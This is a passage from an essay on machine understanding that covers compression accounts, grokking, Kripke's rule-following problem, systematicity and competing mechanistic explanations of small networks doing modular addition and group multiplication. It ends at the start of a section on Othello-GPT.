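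Deciding what counts as one fact is hard, though. Joining four laws with "and" produces a single statement that explains nothing. Friedman replies that it still counts as four, because someone could have grounds for accepting one part without the others, but he admits that he can say little about what makes grounds separate. In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) develops the related view that science explains by reusing a few patterns of argument to reach many conclusions. He faces a similar problem, since the single pattern "p, therefore p" can be used to derive anything one already accepts. Kitcher tries to exclude such patterns because they put so few restrictions on their contents.

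Counting symbols, rather than facts or patterns, avoids both problems. Joining four laws with "and" does not make them shorter, and deriving every fact from itself requires writing every fact down first.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) describes a fellow student who memorized a logical proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician doesn't need to memorize the proof, because she can rebuild it from the rules of the system and a general idea of how it goes. Wilkenfeld thinks understanding the proof consists in this ability, and that the ability is not just a result of understanding it.

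By his definition, one person understands something better than another in a given context to the extent that their representation of it, together with their process for using that representation, can generate more information from an accurate and shorter description. The information must be of a kind that is useful in that context, and some of it must be about what is relevant there. Knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses, for example, does not help a student understand logic.

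Wilkenfeld's definition compares two people, so it does not specify how much compression is enough or how to trade length against accuracy. For example, Chen and colleagues' EQUATION is shorter than a long table of measured distances but scored worse on their imaginary test. Wilkenfeld also treats understanding as a state of persons, so anyone who applies his definition to a network is extending it.

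### A table of sums and a rule

To measure compression, Wilkenfeld uses minimum description length, a principle from statistics that recommends the model with the smallest

total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

The second part covers whatever the model leaves out, such as corrections to its mistakes.

Addition on a 113-hour clock is a simple example. Each sum has 113 possible answers, so specifying one takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. If the sums are in a fixed order, a table needs to list only the answers.

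| Description | Contents | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 12,769 answers | About 87,100 |
| Table that treats a + b and b + a as one sum | 6,441 answers | About 43,900 |
| The rule (a+b)%113 | 9 characters of 8 bits each | 72 |

The sign % means "take the remainder after dividing by". All three descriptions give every answer, so the second part of the total is zero. The rule is this short only for a reader or computer that already knows what + and % mean. Explaining them would take extra space, but the same amount for a clock of any size. On a clock with 1,130 hours, the full table would need about 13 million bits, while the rule would grow by only one character.

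### Why training can favour the rule

Training does not minimize description length directly, but Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay is often enough to favour a general circuit over a memorizing one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A network reduces its training error by raising the logits of the right answers, which usually takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. If two circuits both get the training examples right, training tends to strengthen the more efficient one. Grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, so the network memorizes first and switches to the general circuit later.

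The general circuit has an advantage because it already gives the right answer to any sum added to the training set, whereas a memorizing circuit has to store each new answer. Nanda and colleagues had suggested something similar in a speculative appendix. Varma and colleagues added that memorizing should be more efficient when there are very few examples. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training-set size in between.

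To test this, they measured the two kinds of circuit separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on large sets of correct sums and kept those whose logits came almost entirely from the waves of the Fourier algorithm. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce logits of the same size, while the generalizing networks did not. However, the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some of the generalizing ones.

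They also used the theory to predict an effect they had not seen reported before, which they called ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on only a few hundred of the same sums. The networks still got the sums in this subset right, but their accuracy on the others fell to nearly zero. With somewhat larger subsets, accuracy on the other sums settled at intermediate levels. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the subset size at which accuracy dropped.

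This is good evidence for the theory, because the networks lost their ability to add even though nothing in the smaller training set contradicted the rule. It also shows that training preserves a general procedure only while that procedure is the more efficient way to fit the examples.

The second new effect, semi-grokking, is a late improvement in accuracy on unseen sums that stops partway. The researchers trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with clearly middling accuracy on unseen sums, including one at 83%. Others stayed on a plateau for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory, because the theory allowed for it but did not require it.

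Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with about 2,000 sums, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Their theory also depends on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that the training method exerts a similar pressure in those cases.

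The efficiency account doesn't require the general circuit to be a procedure. In a small simulation, Varma and colleagues used two lookup tables as the competing circuits. One held the right answers to both the training and test questions, and the researchers made it more efficient and slower to learn than the other. The simulation produced the usual late improvement. A grokking curve is therefore consistent with a switch to a more efficient circuit that covers more cases, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out how that circuit works.

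### Measuring a network's complexity

A network can have small weights and still need a long description. A weight of 0.03718264 is smaller than one of 0.5 but takes more digits to write. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that weight decay can therefore shrink a network's weights while leaving a lot of information in their later digits, and they tried to measure description length itself.

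In theory, the right measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A very short program can print a million 1s, but printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the digits themselves. No general method can calculate this length, but the combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit, because together they reproduce the original.

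Compressing a network's raw weights reveals little, because they contain a lot of random detail left over from their starting values and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network first, by rounding its weights to more widely spaced values and replacing its grids of weights with simpler ones built from fewer independent patterns. They searched for the version that bzip2, a standard file-compression program, could compress most while keeping the training error within a set distance of the original's. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

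They applied this to networks learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Complexity rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without weight decay or similar regularization stayed complex and did not generalize. The rise and fall also appeared when they allowed more or less error in the simplified versions. Beckmann and Queloz say the fall is hard to explain if networks only match superficial patterns.

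The result depends heavily on how complexity is measured. With bzip2 alone, complexity barely changed during training. With rounding alone, the researchers missed the pattern for addition and subtraction in networks trained with only weight decay. Their main results also come from networks trained with an extra penalty on the number of independent patterns in the weights, which is one of the properties their measure exploits, so some of the fall in complexity was to be expected. Because generalization and the fall in complexity happened together, the measurements do not show that one caused the other, although DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking.

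The networks were also still far from compact. A one-layer network of this design has about 225,000 weights, which take up about seven million bits at 32 bits per weight. A fortieth of that would be about 180,000 bits, roughly twice the length of the full table of answers. DeMoss and colleagues used their measurements to calculate an upper limit on the networks' error rate on new cases, but even their simplest networks were too complex for the limit to guarantee anything. Someone who knew the Fourier algorithm could describe in a few lines how such a network adds, but bzip2 cannot discover that description, so the compressed size tells us little about the mechanism.

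A later study, Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), trained simpler networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the training data made generalization come about four times sooner, while doubling the width of the network made it come only about 1.2 times sooner. This fits Varma and colleagues' emphasis on the amount of data. But a weight decay of about 1 sharply divided the configurations that grokked from those that did not. On Varma and colleagues' theory, the strength of weight decay should affect how long a network takes to generalize, not whether it eventually does. This is not a clear refutation, because very strong weight decay might stop a network learning anything, and a run with weak decay might end too soon. The weights also shrank steadily during the transition, but measuring their size does not test DeMoss and colleagues'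 claim about description length.

### Compression without understanding

One objection to treating compression as evidence of understanding is that bzip2, the program DeMoss and colleagues used, can shrink a Chinese novel and restore every character, but nobody thinks it understands the novel.

Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which someone notices a run of similar symbols in a proof, remembers a quick rule for that run and memorizes the rest. He agrees that this would not help them understand the proof. He replies that his account concerns the kinds of compression people would find useful, which usually do bring understanding. This reply excludes bzip2, but a defender of machine understanding cannot rely on it, because it would exclude networks for the same reason.

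A better reply is that bzip2 returns only what someone put in. If it compresses a third of the clock sums, it can restore only that third, whereas a network that has learned the rule can also supply the rest. Wilkenfeld also says that understanding requires applying what one already has to new cases. *Compressing Graphs*, which builds on his account, adds a different requirement beyond a small file. It proposes that the content of understanding is a compressible graph, a structure of items and the links between them.

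A description can also be accurate and general but too hard to use. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine who can force a win from any position, yet a beginner who knows them may have no idea who is winning. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a similar objection to unification accounts. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), which makes the system more unified but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only memorize such a system, so for them it would not be compression. His definition also requires a process that can generate the information, which the chess beginner lacks.

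This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the work needed to get from the description to an answer matters as well as the description's length. A network that answers in one pass through a fixed number of layers can only use rules that it can carry out in that pass. Nanda and colleagues' network can do this for addition. It can't use the same compact circuit to work out which number to add to 55 to get 13, because it can only be asked for the sum of two numbers.

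### When a shortcut is shorter

Suppose a training set contains only clock sums whose total is below 113. The rule "a+b" gets all of them right and takes three characters, compared with nine for "(a+b)%113". It is therefore the better model by description length, but it fails on every sum whose total is 113 or more.

On the full set of sums, "a+b" is right 6,441 times and wrong 6,328 times. Listing the correct answers for those mistakes would take about 43,000 bits, so the nine-character rule now gives a much shorter total. Compression therefore favours the true rule only if the data include enough cases where the shortcut fails.

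Wilkenfeld discusses a version of this problem with 22 measurements scattered around a simple curve. A more complicated formula can fit the measurements exactly, and may be shorter than the simple curve plus a list of its 22 errors. He accepts that the complicated formula gives more understanding of those 22 measurements, if they are all we care about. The simple curve gives more understanding of their place in the wider world, because it predicts further measurements better. This seems right, but it means that the choice between the two descriptions depends on their accuracy on new cases.

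The length of a rule also depends on the language it is written in. In ordinary notation, making numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock takes six extra characters, but a network that represents numbers as angles needs nothing extra. Wilkenfeld follows statisticians in holding that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive and the data are rich. With little data, the language can determine which rule is simplest, so the rule that looks simplest to a researcher may not be the simplest for the network.

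### Domains without a short rule

No short rule produces a list of birthdays or random digits. But there may be nothing in such a list to understand, so these examples don't show that understanding is possible without compression.

Single events are harder to explain in terms of compression. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, although she has learned only one fact and has no general theory of meetings. He replies that his wife understands his lateness better because she can work out what might have prolonged the meeting and how he felt about it. That explains the difference between them, but he also allows that his daughter understands somewhat. If she does, compression explains how one person can understand more than another, but a little understanding may not require it.

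Most subjects lie between birthdays and clock sums. The shortest accurate description of English past tenses would include a rule that covers forms such as "jumped" and a long list of exceptions such as "went". Someone who knew only the rule would have a shorter description but a worse grasp of English, so researchers should compare descriptions only when they cover the same cases.

### What compression can show

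Compression is not sufficient for understanding, since a network could compress its training examples very well by learning a shortcut. Whether it is necessary depends on what has to be short, and the whole network does not have to be. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart and can also work out products by repeated addition, and having memorized the table does not make him understand multiplication any less. Similarly, removing the wrong answers that Doshi and colleagues' network had memorized would have made it simpler without changing how it added. A language model stores so many unrelated facts that we could learn almost nothing about how it does arithmetic from its total complexity.

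The compression requirement is more plausible for a single circuit. If a circuit of limited size gives right answers across a very large domain, it must be shorter than a table of those answers. Its compactness then follows from how much it covers, and is a sign of a general procedure rather than a further ingredient of understanding. The estimate of 180,000 bits for a network that adds on a 113-hour clock suggests that even this sign may be missing on a small domain.

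An experiment could show how well low complexity indicates that a network has learned the rule. Researchers could train many networks on the same examples, choose pairs with equal scores on an ordinary test but different measured complexity, and then test both on cases where likely shortcuts fail. If the simpler network in each pair usually did better, complexity would be useful evidence about networks whose algorithms nobody has worked out. If it did no better, low complexity would be little reason to think a network had learned the rule.

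## Whether a network follows a rule, and which one

A network may learn a short, general rule other than the one its trainers intended, because different rules can agree on every example anyone has checked. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a deeper problem by asking what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. He argued that even complete knowledge of a machine's workings would not answer this.

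### Plus and quus

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her this is a mistake, because by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus, so to keep using the word as before, she should answer 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke agrees the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic lets her appeal to any fact about her past behaviour or her mind.

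She might say that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of stones and then counting them together. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, since she has only ever counted heaps up to a certain size. She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125, even before anyone asked. That would rule out this version of quus, but the sceptic can define another that differs from plus only for numbers too long for her to add in a lifetime. Paul Boghossian's survey *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) points out that if she means plus, there are infinitely many truths about how she ought to apply the word, while her dispositions are finite. Kripke also thought dispositions were the wrong kind of fact, because they determine what she will answer, not what she ought to answer.

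Kripke rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word, calling it "insane and intolerable". He tried to describe how we can go on talking about meaning without the kind of fact the sceptic demands.

### Why a machine's workings do not fix the right answers

A network that computed quus would differ physically from one that added, because some part of it would have to respond to whether a number was 57 or more. If researchers found that part and disabled it, the network should stop answering 5 for such numbers. Mechanistic evidence can therefore show which of the two operations a network carries out on the inputs it can take. This is useful in practice because networks can learn rules rather like quus, such as the shortcut "a+b", which gives the right answer to clock sums only while the total stays below 113.

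Kripke's objection is about which answers are correct. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs it from Kripke's 1984 lecture. No physical machine multiplies every pair of numbers, because its memory is finite and its parts wear out. Burgess defines "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero for anything larger. If the limit is high enough, everything a calculator does in its working life fits both multiplication and nultiplication.

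Kripke objects to the reply that the calculator would always give the product if it had unlimited memory and never malfunctioned. He argues that malfunctioning isn't a physical property, because we can't say that a calculator has malfunctioned until we know which program it is supposed to be running. If it answers 5 to 68 + 57, it may be a broken adding machine or a quus machine working correctly, with the same wiring either way. We can ask what an ordinary calculator's designers intended, but Kripke points out that we couldn't do this with a machine that had fallen from the sky, and that we can't do it with a brain.

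A trained network is somewhere in between, because people choose its task but not its algorithm. The answers that training rewarded don't determine which rule the network is supposed to follow, even if training can give an internal state a function, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on only 30% of the possible sums, so an operation that agreed with addition on those sums and gave 5 for all the others would have fitted the training answers equally well. Weight decay helps explain why the network learned addition instead, but not why addition is what it ought to compute.

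A better reply is that the standard comes from the researchers, who already have addition in mind when they ask whether a network adds, and mark its answers accordingly. Kripke could still ask what makes it true that they mean addition, but that question applies to everyone, so it gives no reason to think that people follow rules and networks do not. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) has the same problem. It uses quus to argue that a model based only on finitely many past uses of a word cannot capture the word's meaning. People also learn "plus" from finitely many uses, so the argument needs an account of what else they have.

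### Systematicity

Experiments can show whether a network carries out the same operation on every case a rule covers. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this question central to debates about neural networks in 1988. They observed that native English speakers who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John", unlike a tourist who has memorized only one of these sentences from a phrasebook. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind applies the same operations to a part wherever it occurs.

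They argued that nothing about a neural network guarantees systematicity, since a network could just as well learn one of the two sentences without the other. Someone could design a network that had to be systematic, but they thought such a network would just be a way of building a conventional symbol-processing machine.

Variable binding, a basic operation in such a machine, associates a name with a value. A computer does it by storing the value at an address in memory, so one program can work with any value. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tested whether a transformer could learn to do this without any such memory built in. Each example was a short program followed by a request for the value of one variable. In a simplified program such as "b = 8, q = b, z = q", the network has to go from z to q, then to b, then to 8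 to find z. The programs in the study had 16 assignments, including irrelevant ones, and the chains took between one and four steps.

The network went through three phases in training. For the first 800 steps it learned only that the answer should be a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned two shortcuts, giving the number on the first line or the number on the second. These often worked because the method for generating programs tended to put the number at the end of a long chain near the top of the program. Late in training, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs the network had not seen.

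To find out how the trained network did it, the researchers used activation patching. They replaced some of the network's activity with its activity on a copy of the program that had a different number at the end of the chain. If patching one position changed the answer to the new number, that position carried the value. In programs where the shortcuts fail, they could trace the value along the chain. In the example above, it would move from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the request for z. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps of longer chains, which suggests that the network uses a similar operation for each step. The researchers also found separate groups of directions for numbers and variable names. Swapping only the activity in these directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

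The network kept the first-line shortcut even after it learned the general mechanism. When the answer is on the first line, the trained network's earliest layers often still send that number straight to the end of the program. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer, so a right answer may come from the shortcut or from the rule, depending on the program. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, by contrast, training removed most of what the network had memorized once the general circuit had formed.

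The evidence has gaps too. In chains of four steps, the researchers could not trace the value past the second variable. They suggest that the network can follow chains of any length, but none of the programs had a chain longer than four. Because later steps take place in later layers, a 12-layer network would presumably run out of layers if the chain were long enough.

Wu, Geiger and Millière describe this network as using its residual stream as a memory with addresses, so someone who agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it has merely built a symbol-processing machine out of neurons. But nobody designed that memory, which shows that a network can acquire one through training. Fodor and Pylyshyn are still right that the architecture does not guarantee systematicity, since the same network relied on shortcuts at step 10,000. That weakens networks as a general explanation of why human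 thought is systematic, but it does not undermine the claim that this network had learned a largely systematic procedure by the end of its training.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Even when researchers know that a network follows a general procedure, they may disagree about which one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers to add on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position equal attention regardless of the input. Both networks got nearly every sum right and represented the numbers as points on circles, but they combined the points differently.

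The network with ordinary attention added angles by the trigonometric method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. This method has to multiply one input's sine or cosine by the other's. A network with fixed attention has no easy way to multiply, and it used the Pizza algorithm, which starts by finding the point halfway between the two numbers.

A 12-hour clock shows why the halfway point is useful. The points halfway between 1 and 3 and between 0 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on this clock, and their halfway points lie on one line through the centre. Pairs with a different total have halfway points on a different line, so the network can find the total from which line the halfway point is closest to. The regions closest to each line look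 like slices of pizza.

For a circle where each step turns through the angle w, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, which creates a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so the halfway point of each pair is the centre, even though the pairs add up to 8 and 10. The factor is then zero, and every possible answer gets the same score.

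On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The Pizza network compensated for these near-opposite pairs by using three main circles with different frequencies. For example, 0 and 29 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 3, where the factor is only 0.08, but the factor is 0.44 at frequency 17 and 0.39 at frequency 44. When the researchers left the network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs a particular distance apart, as the formula predicts. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the Clock network with the same number.

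Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetry compares the effect of a slight change to the first number's representation with the effect of the same change to the second's. The Pizza uses only the average of the two, so the effects should be the same, whereas in the Clock they usually differ. Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers. It is 0 if the distance completely determines the score and close to 1 if the distance makes hardly any difference.

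| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

When the researchers kept one circle of the Pizza network at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though this network didn't use the Clock algorithm. Barez and colleagues estimate that 75% is typical for a circuit, so an explanation can fit as well as most and still describe the wrong algorithm.

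Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between the two extremes. Small changes to the design could switch a network sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm side by side, and others used neither algorithm.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Because 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that only one of the 7 × 13 = 91 numbers in this range is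 on both lists, and here it is 10.

This doesn't work directly on a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues found that the neurons do something similar with lists that are only approximately regular. On a circle with frequency 17, for example, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. A neuron might be active when the answer is one of these five numbers, most of which are seven apart. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and the right answer is the number that best fits all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. They found the same pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, with between one and four layers.

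They call this an abstract algorithm, meaning a general plan that leaves open details such as how a network combines its two inputs. The Clock and the Pizza differ in that detail, so both papers can be right. The general plan is enough to tell whether a network memorized its sums, but researchers have to know whether the network uses the Pizza before they can predict which sums it will get wrong after losing two of its circles.

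### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

A more serious disagreement arose over networks that learned to combine shuffles. Three cards in a row can be shuffled in six ways, counting the one that leaves them in place. Doing two shuffles in succession always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and for every shuffle there is one that reverses it. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group and call combining two of its members multiplication. The order can matter, unlike in addition. The main experiments used five cards, which gives 120 shuffles and 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles.

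In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks represent shuffles as matrices, which are square grids of numbers. With three cards, each shuffle corresponds to a turn or flip of a triangle with equal sides, which moves the corners the same way the shuffle moves the cards. A two-by-two matrix can describe each turn or flip, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. To score a possible answer, the network multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If the answer is right, the triangle ends up where it started and the score is 2. The three answers that leave it flipped each score 0, and the two that leave it turned each score −1.

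On this account, the Clock is a special case that uses only turns. The diagonal of the final matrix adds up to 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score. In Chughtai and colleagues' main five-card network, scores of this kind from two sets of matrices explained about 85% of the variation in the logits. Keeping only those scores reduced the network's loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that individual neurons respond to sets of shuffles called cosets. All the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 2, for example, form a coset. With three cards, one neuron could check whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place 3, by adding two numbers from this table:

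| Place | If the first shuffle moves the card from place 1 to here | If the second shuffle moves the card from here to place 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 |

Suppose the first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, and the second swaps places 2 and 3. The card goes from place 1 to place 2 and then to place 3, and the two numbers, 0 and 0, add up to 0. If the second shuffle instead leaves all the cards alone, the total is 0 + 2 = 2. The total is zero only when the card ends in place 3. These neurons replace negative totals with zero, so a neuron with the signs reversed has to cover the cases this one misses. By combining many such checks, the network can identify the shuffle.

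Stander and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the network. When they reversed the signs of both numbers, totals of zero stayed at zero and accuracy remained at 100%, but reversing only one sign reduced accuracy to zero. They also changed every neuron so that it made negative totals positive instead of replacing them with zero. This let one neuron compute what had previously taken two, and the network's loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The matrix explanation does not predict this improvement. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits the coset explanation equally well, and they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the single numbers that record whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

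### Comparing explanations by what they prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked for a stricter way to compare explanations. They reasoned that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. They started with an idealized copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated how far the right answer's logit exceeds the others. Then they calculated the most that the real network's logits could differ from the copy's. For any input where the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must give the right answer.

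They tried this on 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, all fully accurate. The coset explanation did not let them prove that any network got even a single pair right. With their own new explanation, they proved an average accuracy of at least 50.4%, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. They proved an accuracy near 100% for roughly half the networks and nothing for the rest. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not, on inspection, match the explanation.

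Their explanation draws on both of the earlier ones. The networks do use matrices, but the matrices rearrange a small set of points, as the triangle's turns and flips rearrange its corners. Recording which corner moves to which is also a way of recording cosets. The new explanation also accounts for why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned one set of four-by-four matrices more often than another of the same size. The more common set needs at least 25 neurons and the other needs 100.

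A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge. They had to turn the informal coset explanation into a proof themselves, and may have made assumptions that were too pessimistic. They did not construct a proof from Chughtai and colleagues' explanation, which does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices. A successful proof is much stronger evidence, because the accuracy it guarantees holds whatever the researchers believe about the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using cosets as described, and got similar results. Passing those interventions therefore did little to confirm the coset explanation, although failing them could have counted against it.

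### When many explanations fit one network

In these disputes, further work revealed differences between the competing explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can rule out all but one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could build this from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

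The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own, and could interpret each circuit's neurons as simple logical operations in an average of 536 ways. They also took two algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be. Both had perfect matches, 159 in all. In a perfect match, changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

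The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers increased the neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to a point. In a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

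Some researchers respond that an explanation should match every step of a network's computation as well as its answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that require this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a faithful explanation similarly. This requirement would exclude explanations that only reproduce the answers, such as a circuit that works on its own but that the full network bypasses. But it is not enough by itself, because both of Méloux and colleagues' algorithms matched the network's steps under intervention. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's activity or show that what it omits has no effect. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments.

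It is also unusually easy to find many explanations for exclusive or, because each has to fit only four combinations of inputs. An explanation of clock addition has to fit thousands of sums, and Nanda and colleagues' explanation also predicted precise patterns in the weights. That makes accidental matches much less likely, though more than one explanation could still fit. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why.

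They also consider whether the choice between explanations matters. If researchers want an explanation to predict or control a network, two explanations that do this equally well may both be acceptable. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and make identical predictions.

### Whether understanding depends on the algorithm

Researchers can disagree about which algorithm a network uses and still agree that it uses one. Chughtai, Stander and Wu and their colleagues all describe networks that combine shuffles by a general procedure rather than storing 14,400 separate answers. But for exclusive or, whose complete table has only four entries, storing the table differs little from following a rule.

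Both the Clock and the Pizza can provide the compact, general circuit that Beckmann and Queloz require for principled understanding. It would be hard to justify accepting only the Clock just because it works more like the way people read clocks. Block's Martians are intelligent although their minds work differently from ours, and two children can both understand multiplication while using different written methods. An ability theorist would agree if the two networks could do the same things.

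The choice of algorithm matters when it affects which cases a network can handle. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, reduced to one circle, still applied the same operation to every pair of numbers but got about two thirds of the sums wrong. It followed a rule systematically, but that rule was not good enough for addition.

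## Counterfactual robustness in models of Othello and planetary orbits

A rule can work in all the usual circumstances and still fail when something changes. A fall in a barometer's reading is useful for forecasting because a storm often follows, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. The philosopher James Woodward argued in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen* that a good explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", which ask how an outcome would change if someone changed one of the things it depends on. A theory of air pressure can be used to answer many of these questions correctly, but a rule that links needles to storms leads to wrong answers.

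Woodward allowed that a rule can explain something even if it fails under some changes. For example, a spring's stretch is proportional to the force on it only until the spring is overstretched, but the rule is still explanatory within that range. If understanding consists in answering questions about what would happen under different conditions, it comes in degrees, depending on how many changes a person or a network can handle.

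Researchers have tested neural networks for this kind of robustness in three ways, and a network can pass one of these tests and fail another. They have given networks new inputs, such as games or solar systems that were not in the training data. They have edited a network's internal state so that it represents a situation other than the one in its input, then checked whether the output is right for the altered situation. They have also trained networks a little further on a new task that depends on the same facts as the old one.

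### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so knowing who placed each disc is not enough to know its current colour.

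In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 was next to C5, or that there was a board at all. They trained two versions of this network, called Othello-GPT, one on championship games and the other on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games not used in training, the championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the other version's 0.01%, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

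There are far too many possible games for the network to memorize them all, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorization directly by training another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5. Black has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. Some of the boards in the missing quarter can also arise from other openings, but the network receives moves rather than boards, and no list of moves in its training data began with C5.

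### Finding the board

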